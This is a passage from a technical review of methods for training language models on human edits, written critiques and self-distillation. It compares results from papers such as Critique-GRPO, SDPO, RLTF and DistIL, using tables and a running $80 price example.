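CLAIR needs a stronger model to make the revisions. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead revised its own long answers using human feedback. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right.

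The annotators made 1,303 edits to 277 answers. Each edit gave a preference pair in which the newer version was preferred. The annotators also made ordinary comparisons, so the researchers could train on those instead. People judged the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the judgements to Elo scores, a rescaled form of the Bradley-Terry model.

| Training data | Elo score |
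|---|---|
| none | 1383 |
| fully revised answers, by imitation | 1377 |
| ordinary comparisons | 1465 |
| original answer and its first edit | 1525 |
| original answer and its full revision | 1612 |
| each version and the next | 1634 |

The last row's 169-point lead over ordinary comparisons means judges would prefer the model trained on edits about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be tiny. Using every step instead of only the full revision made no significant difference. As with CLAIR, training on the contrast between the original and revised answers helped, while imitating the revised answers did almost nothing.

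Highlighting added little time, probably because annotators had to read both answers carefully in either case. They took 455 seconds per pair of answers with highlighting and 419 seconds for a comparison alone.

The human feedback was mostly non-directive, since people gave a location and a reason and the model wrote the correction. But CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test revisions made without the highlights. The model might have improved its answers nearly as much without any human feedback, so the experiment supports training on edits more than collecting complaints.

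### Whether an edited pair is a preference

CLAIR labels the revision as the better answer without anyone comparing it with the original. If a reviewer wrongly changes line 1 of the $80 problem to "25% of $80 is $25", the false line becomes part of the preferred answer and training pushes the model away from the true one. Metz and colleagues avoided this by keeping only corrections that earned a higher reward than the original, but they had access to the true reward. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their intermediate versions may be worse than the ones before, for example because the style has become inconsistent halfway through.

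*RLHF-Blender* (2023), an interface for collecting human feedback, lets developers train on a correction directly or turn it into a comparison that the corrected version wins. Jeon and colleagues also treat an improved path as a comparison with the robot's original. But if the revision always wins, the label is predictable, so all the information is in the revised text. Pairing an original with its revision therefore gives a directive correction in the form of a preference.

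The form of the feedback still affects what the model learns. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies people who edit a model's draft for their own use. The edited text can serve as an example to imitate or as the winner of a preference pair, and the model can also be trained to reduce the amount of editing.

Edits fit the Bradley-Terry model under one main assumption. The user must be more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how much more likely the better text is under the ideal model. The probability that one text is preferred to another then depends on the difference in how much editing each would need.

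The theory also predicts when each use of an edit works best. Training a model to imitate edited text works less well if users stop editing before the text is ideal, and more data won't remove the resulting error. Preference training only needs the edit to improve the text, but it requires pairs that cover the relevant kinds of answers.

Misra and colleagues tested this with Qwen 3 32B as a simulated user who had hidden tastes, such as for bullet points or a professional greeting. In some of the training data, the user edited each draft to satisfy every taste. In the rest, the user picked only some of the tastes to satisfy in each draft. The figures measure how much editing the trained model's drafts needed, relative to their length, so lower is better.

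| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

With partial edits, DPO did better than imitation on both tasks, as the theory predicts. With full edits, imitation did better on summaries and DPO did better on emails. Adding the two losses worked far better than either alone on summaries, but on emails with partial edits it was little better than no training. The last row shows a procedure that tries the three trained models during use and increasingly picks the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was never the best, but it was within 0.1 of the best in every column.

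When the edits were complete, training with DPO produced worse summaries than no training. Misra and colleagues report that DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and CH-Wang and colleagues also saw DPO fail on small edits. Other losses worked better, but the best one varied. CLAIR did best with APO-zero, which makes the preferred answer more likely. The edits collected by CH-Wang and colleagues worked best with APO-down, a related loss that makes both answers less likely, but lowers the rejected one more.

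The rejected answer can also cause problems. In the $80 problem, "$80" would be right if the shop had raised the price by $20 instead of 25%. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) warns that a model trained only on examples that reject such an answer may avoid it even when it is right. The paper proposes adding a reverse pair, with a prompt for which the rejected answer is right and the correction is wrong.

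### Written feedback and edits from people

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries to write critiques and corrections. For each answer, three to five annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences about how helpful it was, and other annotators then edited the answer to address that feedback. After filtering, the data contained feedback on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461. Nobody edited answers that most annotators had called perfect or not helpful at all, since perfect answers needed no changes and unhelpful ones needed a complete rewrite.

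The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to write feedback and another to make edits. At first, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. Human editors keep most of an answer, so a model that imitates them can predict most of the text by copying. To fix this, the researchers used preferences to train a Bradley-Terry reward model to score good edits above unchanged answers and edits that ignored the feedback. Reinforcement learning with this reward stopped the copying that came from imitating corrections.

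Wang and colleagues then used the two models to improve answers by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. AlpacaEval has fairly simple requests, and Arena Hard has difficult ones.

| Procedure | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| first answer | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| the answering model writes both feedback and edit | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| trained feedback model, answering model edits | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| trained edit model, no feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |
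| both trained models, before reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| both trained models, after reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 87.0 |

The fourth row is direct revision by a model trained on human edits. It did best on the simple requests, so feedback was unnecessary or even harmful for those. On the difficult requests, feedback raised the score from 84.5 to 86.4. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly ±1.5 points, so this is only modest evidence that the critique helped.

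The content of the feedback mattered as well as the quantity. Many of the generated comments described an answer's quality without saying what to improve. Wang and colleagues generated more comments and favoured those with words such as "however", "improve" and "lack". Increasing the number of useful comments per answer from about 2 to 16 raised the Arena Hard score from 87.0 to 89.0. Wang and colleagues didn't separate comments that explained a fault from those that proposed a repair.

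The system also beat resampling, in which picking the best of 16 independent answers scored 88.5. Using a similar amount of computation, the system produced eight answers with extensive feedback and editing and scored 91.0, or 92.7 when a newer model chose the winner. In a small human test, annotators rated the system's answer better for 16 prompts, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. Excluding ties, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

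Finally, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the system's final answers and tested them without feedback. Nemotron, which had written the first drafts, rose from 85.0 to 88.4 on Arena Hard. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 18.3 to 55.5, but it was learning from much larger models and its answers became more than twice as long. The study didn't include a model fine-tuned on the best of 16 unedited answers, so it's unclear how much the feedback and edits added.

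### Reward models that write critiques

A reward model can also write a critique before it judges an answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, distinguishes scalar reward models, which output only a number, from generative models, which write a critique, and semi-scalar models, which do both. As with revision, writing a critique first allows more computation before the verdict.

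So far, writing a critique first hasn't reliably improved the judgement. *Think Twice* (2025) compares reward models on three tests of whether they choose the better answer. The leading scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8, while GPT-4o, which criticised the answers before judging them, averaged 77.7, though it did better on one test (73.8 against 70.5). Models trained to reason at length before judging beat both the scalar models and those that only wrote a critique first, once they had more than 14 billion parameters. Smaller ones did worse than even weak scalar models, and one with 7 billion parameters averaged 64.3.

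These models differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the critique. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model on the same preference pairs, one to give only a verdict and the other to write a critique first. The result would also depend on the quality of the critiques. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which critiques from a general-purpose model were less useful for predicting preferences than critiques from a model trained to write them.

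A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for training generative reward models with human critiques, includes a test for this based on the HelpSteer3 feedback. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback on a pair of answers into a short checklist, and the test counts how many points in the model's critique match it. If *M* is the amount of matching, *a* the number of claims in the critique and *h* the number of points on the checklist, the score is

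F1 = 2*M* / (*a* + *h*).

A critique that makes four claims, three of which match items on a five-item checklist, scores (2 × 3)/(4 + 5), or 0.67. Adding vague or invented complaints lowers the score, even if the model picks the right answer, because it increases the number of claims without adding matches.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, even a good critique can help the language model only by making the score more accurate, because the model never receives the critique itself.

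## Reinforcement learning with written feedback

Several recent reinforcement learning methods use the text of a critique instead of reducing it to a score. They train the model on revisions it writes after feedback, train it to predict the feedback, or use the feedback to rescore each token of its original answer. The goal is for the trained model to answer well without feedback.

### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves out

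The usual baseline is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, a checker gives answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, and the answer's advantage has the same formula as a critique's in CTRL:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are again the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

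Suppose the model answers the $80 problem eight times and gets it right once. With rewards of 1 and 0, *μ* is 0.125 and *σ* is about 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. That −0.4 applies to the whole wrong answer, including line 1, which is correct. Over many groups this partly evens out, because line 1 also appears in right answers, but separating the good line from the bad one takes a lot of answers.

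As in CTRL, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail eight times in a row 92% of the time, so it usually learns nothing from the hardest problems.

In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Base stopped improving at about 45% accuracy and Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, at about 66%. Using 32,000 training problems instead of 4,000 barely raised either model's peak accuracy. After training on 4,000 problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base still failed all four attempts at 29% of them, and Qwen3-8B at 3.75%.

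### Three kinds of feedback on persistent failures

Zhang and colleagues then had the trained models revise their wrong answers to these leftover problems. The feedback was a verdict alone, a verdict with the right answer, or a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o. A problem counts as repaired in the table if the model corrected at least one of its four wrong answers to that problem.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, answers repaired | Problems repaired | Qwen3-8B, answers repaired | Problems repaired |
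|---|---|---|---|---|
| verdict | 2.1% | 7.1% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| verdict and right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 10.7% |
| step-by-step critique | 36.5% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 20.0% |

Critiques did far better than verdicts, but the reported repair rates overstate their success because they leave out wrong answers for which GPT-4o produced no usable critique. It produced one for only 60% of Qwen2.5's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's. If the omitted answers count as unrepaired, the rates fall to about 22% for Qwen2.5 and 5% for Qwen3. This is still ten times the rate with verdicts for Qwen2.5, the weaker model, but not much above it for Qwen3.

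Telling the models the right answer made almost no difference, even though they were graded on their final answers and only had to copy it. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that an answer without an explanation gives little guidance. Perhaps the models solved the problem again and used their own answers. Either way, copying the final answer can't easily explain why the critiques worked.

The critiques could still have worked by revealing the method. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues print, which is about a sphere inside a cone, GPT-4o goes through the solution in seven steps and marks a formula as wrong. It then sets out the correct approach and gives the final answer, 7/25. The critique therefore contains the error's location, an explanation and much of a full correction, so the repair rates don't show what an explanation would do by itself.

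### Putting the revisions into the group

In the Critique-GRPO training method, the model writes seven answers to each problem and revises each of them after a critique. The method adds one of the revisions to the seven original answers and applies the GRPO formula to all eight. If the seven answers fail and the revision succeeds, the revision gets an advantage of 2.6 and each original answer gets −0.4. Without the revision, all seven advantages would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Training also treats the revision as an answer to the problem alone, so the model learns to write it without a critique.

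The method also changes how strongly training pushes each token of a revision. For a token to which the model gives probability *p*, the weight is

0.1*p* / (*p* + 0.1)².

This is largest when *p* is 0.1, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when *p* is 0.9. The training signal therefore goes mostly to steps to which the model assigned a low but not negligible probability, where a repair would usually be.

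The next table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that removes some sources of bias.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
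| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Step-by-step critiques gave the best results, beating Dr. GRPO by 4.4 points for one model and 3.8 for the other. A verdict alone beat it by 2.0 and 1.6 points. The verdict only repeats information already in the reward, so its gain must come from the second attempt and the way training uses it.

The benefit of the critiques over the verdict is also less certain than it appears from the averages. For Qwen2.5, nearly three quarters of that benefit comes from two small competition sets, on which the model solved five more of the 70 problems with critiques than with the verdict.

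Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time for Qwen2.5. GRPO without its penalty for moving away from the original model scored 42.7%. Adding one randomly chosen revision raised this to 43.3%, and choosing better revisions raised it to 44.0%. The new token weights then raised it to 47.1%, so most of the improvement came from how training used the revisions. No run applied these weights to the model's ordinary answers, although doing so might also have helped.

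The content of the critiques mattered. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the feedback made training unstable and lowered performance. But the critic didn't have to be a stronger model. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% using critiques it wrote itself with the answer key, and 66.1% using critiques it wrote without the key.

The same experiments also tested imitation, with results less favourable to critiques than those in the original *Critique Fine-Tuning* paper. Qwen2.5 averaged 34.8% after imitating critiques, 35.2% after imitating revisions and 33.0% after imitating expert solutions. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2%, 59.5% and 56.3% respectively. All of these scores are well below GRPO's. Qwen2.5 reached 43.2% when it was trained with GRPO first and then imitated revisions of the remaining failures, about 4 points less than when revisions were included throughout.

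### Learning the first answer from the second

Ordinary reinforcement learning can be applied to a whole conversation, in which the model answers, gets feedback, revises, and earns a reward for each answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that this usually improved first answers little more than GRPO without feedback did. The model can earn the second reward by getting better at using feedback, which doesn't help a user who wants a good first answer.

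Their first method, RLTF-SD, trains the model to give the revised answer in response to the original prompt. It differs from imitating revisions because it also learns from failed ones. Each revision gets the advantage

reward of the revision − average reward of the first answers.

Suppose the model solves a problem in two of eight first attempts, and all eight revisions are right. If training compared the revisions with each other, as GRPO does, every advantage would be 0, even though the feedback raised accuracy from 25% to 100%. Subtracting the mean reward of the first attempts instead gives each revision an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. This advantage falls to 0 only when the first attempts are all right too, and by then the model no longer needs feedback on this problem.

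The model wrote the revisions with the feedback in its prompt, so they aren't a fair sample of what it would write without the feedback. The exact correction multiplies each revision's weight by its probability without the feedback divided by its probability with it. If each of 200 tokens is only 10% less likely without the feedback, that ratio is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. A few revisions would then dominate training. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and results were better without the correction, even though omitting it introduces some bias.

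The second method, RLTF-FM, adds a task to reinforcement learning in which the model predicts the critique of its own answer. The target is the same as in Critique Fine-Tuning, but the answers change as the model improves. The added task is meant to help when success is rare, because rewards then give little guidance. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs on the order of 100 answers to reliably estimate even one component of the change that would increase its reward. With critiques, it can learn from every failed answer. The paper's mathematical analysis supports this reasoning for a simplified model whose training answers don't change, but it doesn't prove that predicting critiques raises the reward.

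The learner was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a far larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the feedback. The tasks included Knights and Knaves (working out who is lying), Shortest Path (finding a route around obstacles), competition mathematics and creative writing. The figures are for the model's first answers, given without feedback. LitBench and WritingBench use scores from 1 to 10.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO over two turns | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
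|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

Both new methods beat both forms of GRPO on every test in the table. The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest on mathematics. Two-turn training didn't improve first answers, except on Binary Matrix, another puzzle. Song and colleagues also tried Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to improve the text without changing the model's parameters. It barely improved results on the puzzles but scored 8.3 on LitBench, close to the new methods' scores.

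In some runs on the puzzles, models trained with reinforcement learning got stuck declaring every problem impossible. A reward of 0 doesn't show a model what else to try, but the model can learn from a critique that a solution exists.

Comparing these methods with GRPO doesn't isolate the value of the written feedback, since they also train on revisions or predict critiques. A closer test kept RLTF-SD the same but replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, the full critiques led to better first answers. But the critic was told to give "concrete, actionable hints", so its critiques could say how to change the answer or correct it outright. The critic was also about 30 times the size of the learner, so it could pass on knowledge that the learner lacked.

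Learning to predict critiques also helped the model revise its own answers. Over up to five rounds of self-criticism and revision, it improved more than a model trained with rewards alone, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Giving each token its own credit

Both of these methods need the model to write a second answer. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced SDPO, which uses the feedback to reassess the first answer instead. The model answers a question *x*. A self-teacher then gets the question and the feedback *f*, and goes through the same answer one token at a time, calculating how likely each possible next token is now. The advantage of a token is

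*A* = log *p*(token | *x*, *f*, answer so far) − log *p*(token | *x*, answer so far),

or the log probability under the self-teacher minus the log probability under the student, the copy without feedback.

In the $80 problem, suppose the model has written "Then it rises by 25%, which is $" and gives "20" a probability of 0.60 and "15" a probability of 0.20. After feedback that the rise applies to the reduced price, the self-teacher gives "20" a probability of 0.05 and "15" a probability of 0.90.

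| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | log(0.05/0.60) ≈ −2.5 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.90 | log(0.90/0.20) ≈ +1.5 |

Training makes "20" less likely at this point and "15" more likely, even though the model never wrote "15". If the feedback doesn't change the probabilities in line 1, the advantages there are 0 and training doesn't change that line. GRPO would have penalized the whole answer equally.

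In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was asked for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to *n*, and it wrote one that included *n*. The feedback was "Don't include n." The self-teacher's probabilities fell sharply around the part of the code that set the upper limit and stayed almost the same elsewhere. The feedback was directive, but the model had to work out which tokens to change.

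This rescoring takes little compute because the self-teacher reads an existing answer instead of writing a new one. But the student and self-teacher share parameters, so training could close the gap between them by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback. The researchers therefore block the loss from changing the self-teacher directly. They also either update it slowly or keep it close to its starting point. When they did neither, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy on programming problems was 36.1% instead of about 50%.

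### SDPO's results

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. Feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus one of the model's own working programs if it had solved the problem in another attempt. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 48.8% after SDPO and 41.2% after GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Training the model to imitate the self-teacher's successful programs gave 42.7%.

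Training apparently used the same 131 problems as the final evaluation, with half of the software tests available for feedback, so the scores are better evidence of how fast the model learned those problems than of how well it would do on new ones. The comparison between the methods is still fair because GRPO had the same advantage.

The experiments on science questions and tool use did have separate test problems. They supplied no written feedback, so when an attempt failed, the self-teacher was given one of the model's successful answers to the same question. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's largest lead was in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% and GRPO's best was 57.5%, but GRPO did better on biology with both models. The rewards alone determined which answer to show, so SDPO had no outside information that GRPO lacked. It made more use of the same rewards by comparing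 the failed answer with a successful one token by token.

On the programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same credit, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, which suggests that the written feedback was more informative than the reward. Giving each token its own credit improved the results further.

SDPO needs a model that can use the feedback. It clearly beat GRPO with the larger Qwen3 models, beat it only slightly with the smallest, and did worse with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The same pattern appeared in revision, where stronger models made better use of feedback that left more for them to work out. Adding GRPO's advantage estimates to SDPO's helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

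The researchers also tested which feedback was most informative. "Self-teacher" is the accuracy of the programs the self-teacher writes before training, and "student" is the trained model's accuracy without feedback.

| What the self-teacher sees | Self-teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| error messages and test results | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| one of the model's own solutions | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| both sources | 42.5% | 48.3% |
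| both sources and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The first row is mostly non-directive feedback, while a working solution is a full correction. The correction has a large advantage before training, when the self-teacher writes programs with it in the prompt. After training, the advantage is only 2.7 points, which is small given standard deviations above 1 point across three runs. Using both solutions and error messages barely changed the self-teacher's accuracy compared with solutions alone, but it improved the student by almost 6 points. The amount that feedback improves a revision is therefore a poor predictor of how much the student learns from it.

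The two sources may complement each other because they cover different problems. A solution is available only if one of the model's attempts succeeded, while a failed program nearly always produces some output. The standard prompt gives the self-teacher the error message only when no solution is available. The table therefore doesn't compare critique and correction on the same failures.

Including the failed attempt made things worse. The self-teacher's new programs then produced the same output as the original attempt 30% of the time, up from 10%, so it was probably sticking too closely to the old approach. (It still reads the old answer when it rescores the tokens, but no longer has a copy of the whole attempt in its prompt.)

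SDPO can also learn from a problem that the model has never solved, which GRPO can't do with a pass-or-fail reward. On programming problems that the untrained model solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts, SDPO trained the model on the feedback after each failure. It needed a third as many attempts to have the same chance of finding a solution as repeated sampling or a conversation containing the earlier feedback.

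### When a better teacher makes the student worse

SDPO moves the student towards a self-teacher that usually gives better answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that moving towards the self-teacher doesn't guarantee improvement, even if the self-teacher is better on average.

The problem is SDPO's basic loss, the reverse KL divergence between the student and the self-teacher. It averages the log ratio of their probabilities over what the student would write, so it puts great weight on any answer that the student gives often and the self-teacher almost never gives. If that answer is mediocre, lowering its probability can raise the probability of a worse one.

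The following table illustrates their argument with three possible answers. The last two columns show the effect of one small, idealised training step under SDPO's loss and under the alternative that Agrawal and colleagues propose.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Self-teacher | Advantage in SDPO | After SDPO step | After alternative step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 1 | 10% | 50% | +1.6 | 13.6% | 14.8% |
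| mediocre | 0.5 | 50% | 1% | −3.9 | 39.1% | 44.8% |
| bad | 0 | 40% | 49% | +0.2 | 47.3% | 40.4% |
| average reward | | 0.35 | 0.51 | | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The self-teacher is clearly better than the student, but the SDPO step lowers the student's average reward. The step takes so much probability from the mediocre answer that the bad answer gains more than the excellent one does. Training until the student matched the self-teacher would raise the average reward, so the objection is to the updates along the way. This problem matters in practice because the self-teacher changes during training and the student never matches it.

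The alternative, DistIL, minimises the forward cross-entropy,

−Σ *p*_teacher(*y*) log *p*_student(*y*),

summed over the possible next tokens *y*. This averages over what the self-teacher would write. A small step then moves the student's probabilities almost directly towards the self-teacher's, so the average reward rises if the self-teacher's is higher. The method adapts DAgger, an older form of imitation learning in which an expert advises a learner in the situations that the learner's own choices lead to. DistIL can also work from samples of the teacher's text without knowing its probabilities, so the teacher could be a person.

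Agrawal and colleagues also object to how SDPO credits early choices. SDPO compares the student and self-teacher at each token separately. If a model picks a poor method in its first line, the disagreement may appear only several lines later, and SDPO won't attribute it to that first line. DistIL adds the later disagreement to the credit for the earlier tokens. In a two-step example built for their proof, crediting each token separately leads to an average reward of 1/3, while including later disagreement leads to 2/5.

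The guarantee assumes that feedback makes the self-teacher at least as good as the student on average. SDPO's programming results fit this assumption, since Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of the problems without feedback and at least 32.5% with it. But wrong feedback can make a model abandon right answers, so a self-teacher given such feedback could be worse than the student. A better loss would then only make the student copy the self-teacher's mistakes more closely.

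Agrawal and colleagues report that DistIL outperformed GRPO, SDPO and another self-distillation method on science, programming and difficult mathematics. With Qwen3-8B on four science subjects, DistIL generally did better than SDPO both at getting at least one of 16 answers right and at getting the majority answer right. It was also steadier; in biology, SDPO's score on the first measure fell noticeably after about 100 training steps. These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how often SDPO took harmful steps like the one in the table.

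### Text against scores, and critique against correction

Written feedback can teach a model more than a score alone. The strongest evidence comes from the two tests that changed the information the model received and kept the rest of the method the same or nearly the same. Full critiques beat bare verdicts in RLTF-SD, and SDPO beat GRPO even when SDPO gave every token equal credit. Comparisons between whole methods are harder to interpret. Critique-GRPO improved results with only a bare verdict, and SDPO improved them on science questions without any written feedback, so some of the benefit that papers attribute to text comes from better use of the reward.

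These results don't settle whether written feedback should explain the error or supply the correction. GPT-4o's critiques in Critique-GRPO could include the method and the answer, the critic in RLTF was supposed to give hints, and SDPO's self-teacher often saw a complete solution. A score contains neither an explanation nor a correction, so text that provides either could outperform it.

Zhang and colleagues use a theoretical argument to show how much the two comparisons can differ. Suppose a solution has five steps with ten options each, and only one sequence is right. If the feedback is only pass or fail, the model may have to try all 10⁵, or 100,000, sequences. If the feedback locates the first wrong step, the model can work out one step at a time, in at most about 10 × 5 = 50 attempts. If the feedback also corrects that step, the model needs only about five attempts.

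In this example, text reduces the number of attempts by a factor of at least 2,000 compared with the score, whereas the correction reduces it by a factor of ten compared with the location. But these are attempts at a single problem. A model that has tried several options for a step might learn why they fail or only which one to use here, and the count is the same in either case. The argument therefore can't show which kind of feedback would help more for the $120 price.

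## Critique, hint or full solution in self-distillation

Self-distillation allows a more controlled comparison of critique and correction than most other kinds of training, because a researcher can keep the model, the problems and the training procedure the same and change only the text the self-teacher sees.

### A step-by-step critique against a reference solution

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, ran this kind of test on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They wanted mathematics problems that the model usually failed but could sometimes solve, so they kept only those it solved in fewer than 5 of 16 attempts and that a much larger model solved reliably. This left 312 problems, 282 for training and 30 for testing.

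They trained the model in three ways:

- **Reward only.** GRPO told the model whether each final answer was right.
- **Reference solution.** The self-teacher saw a complete solution by a stronger model.
- **Step-aligned critique.** The self-teacher saw feedback on the model's own answer, step by step. The critic was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 19 times the size of the learner, and it had the reference solution to work from.

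In the last two conditions, the self-teacher was a frozen copy of the original model. The table shows each method's best score across seven checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), with 12 answers to each test problem.

| Training | Average accuracy | Most common answer right | At least one answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
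| step-aligned critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The critique did best on every measure. Its 16.11-point lead over GRPO is hard to interpret because the critique, unlike the reward, contained knowledge from a much larger model. Its 5.27-point lead over the reference solution is more informative because stronger models supplied the text in both conditions.

### Penalties for correct steps

Kara and Ersoy explain the result with the token advantages that SDPO also uses, which compare the probability of each token with and without the extra text. When the self-teacher had the reference solution, almost every token of the model's answer got a negative advantage, even in an answer that was correct throughout. The solution was phrased differently and took the steps in a different order, so the self-teacher assigned higher probability to different words.

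Suppose the reference solution to the $80 problem multiplies 80 by 0.75 and then by 1.25, while the critique repeats the model's correct first line and corrects the second. The probabilities below are invented, and the advantages are in brackets.

| Token in the model's answer | Student | Self-teacher with reference solution | Self-teacher with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25" at the start of line 1 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.30 (−1.0) | 0.98 (+0.2) |
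| "20" in line 2 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.05 (−2.5) | 0.05 (−2.5) |

Both texts make the wrong token less likely. But the reference solution also makes the model less likely to write a good opening, so part of the training goes into changing the model's style, as it does when a model imitates a textbook solution.

The earlier experiments on Python programs also favoured small repairs of the model's own code over reference solutions.

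### What the winning critique contained

The step-aligned critique is really a correction. Kara and Ersoy told the critic to copy the correct steps, replace the first wrong step with the right one in the model's own style, and continue from there to the final answer. For the $80 problem, the critic would repeat line 1, state that line 2 is wrong, and write that the rise is 25% of $60, which is $15, so the item costs $75. The only part with no directive content is a short verdict on each step, with a phrase naming the error.

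The experiment therefore compares two kinds of correction, a local one carried through to the answer and an independent solution, so it provides no evidence that a model learns better from an explanation than from a correction.

Kara and Ersoy also looked at what happened to the advantages when the critic wrote its feedback differently:

- **Approval without copying.** If the critic only wrote something like "This step is correct", the correct tokens got negative advantages, much as they did with a reference solution. The self-teacher had been told that the step was right but still expected other words.
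- **Copying everything.** If the critic copied the wrong step too and added a correction afterwards, the advantages were overwhelmingly positive. Training on them would have reinforced the mistake.
- **Unfinished answers.** If the model had run out of space after a poor start, the critic wrote what amounted to a new solution, and the advantages resembled those for a reference solution.

Kara and Ersoy suggest that induction heads are responsible. These parts of a language model find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make the token that followed it more likely. The self-teacher therefore gives a copied step a higher probability, whether the step is right or wrong. This could also explain why SDPO did worse when the self-teacher's prompt included the failed attempt. However, the evidence on these variants comes from plots of advantages in sample answers, and Kara and Ersoy don't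 report the accuracy of models trained with the variants.

One of their printed examples shows another weakness. The problem asks how many solutions there are to 2*x* + 3*y* = 763. The model looked for integer solutions and correctly answered that there are infinitely many. But the reference answer is 127, because it counts only non-negative integer solutions, a condition the printed problem doesn't mention. The critic added this condition and marked the model's fourth step as an error, but it labelled the fifth step "Correct" even though that step contained the rejected conclusion. The self-teacher then penalised sound reasoning because of the unstated condition.

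### How much 30 problems can show

Each model answered 30 problems 12 times, and the critique led the reference solution by 19 correct answers out of 360. Two problems that one model always solved and the other never did would produce a gap of 24 answers, more than the whole lead. The paper doesn't give the standard error of the difference, and readers can't calculate it without the results for each problem.

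The most common answer was right on 17 problems after training with the critique and on 13 after training with the reference solution. This is weak evidence that the critique works better. If the two models differed on only four problems, all in the critique's favour, a split that one-sided would occur one time in eight even if each difference were equally likely to go either way. If they differed on more problems, with some going the other way, the evidence would be weaker.

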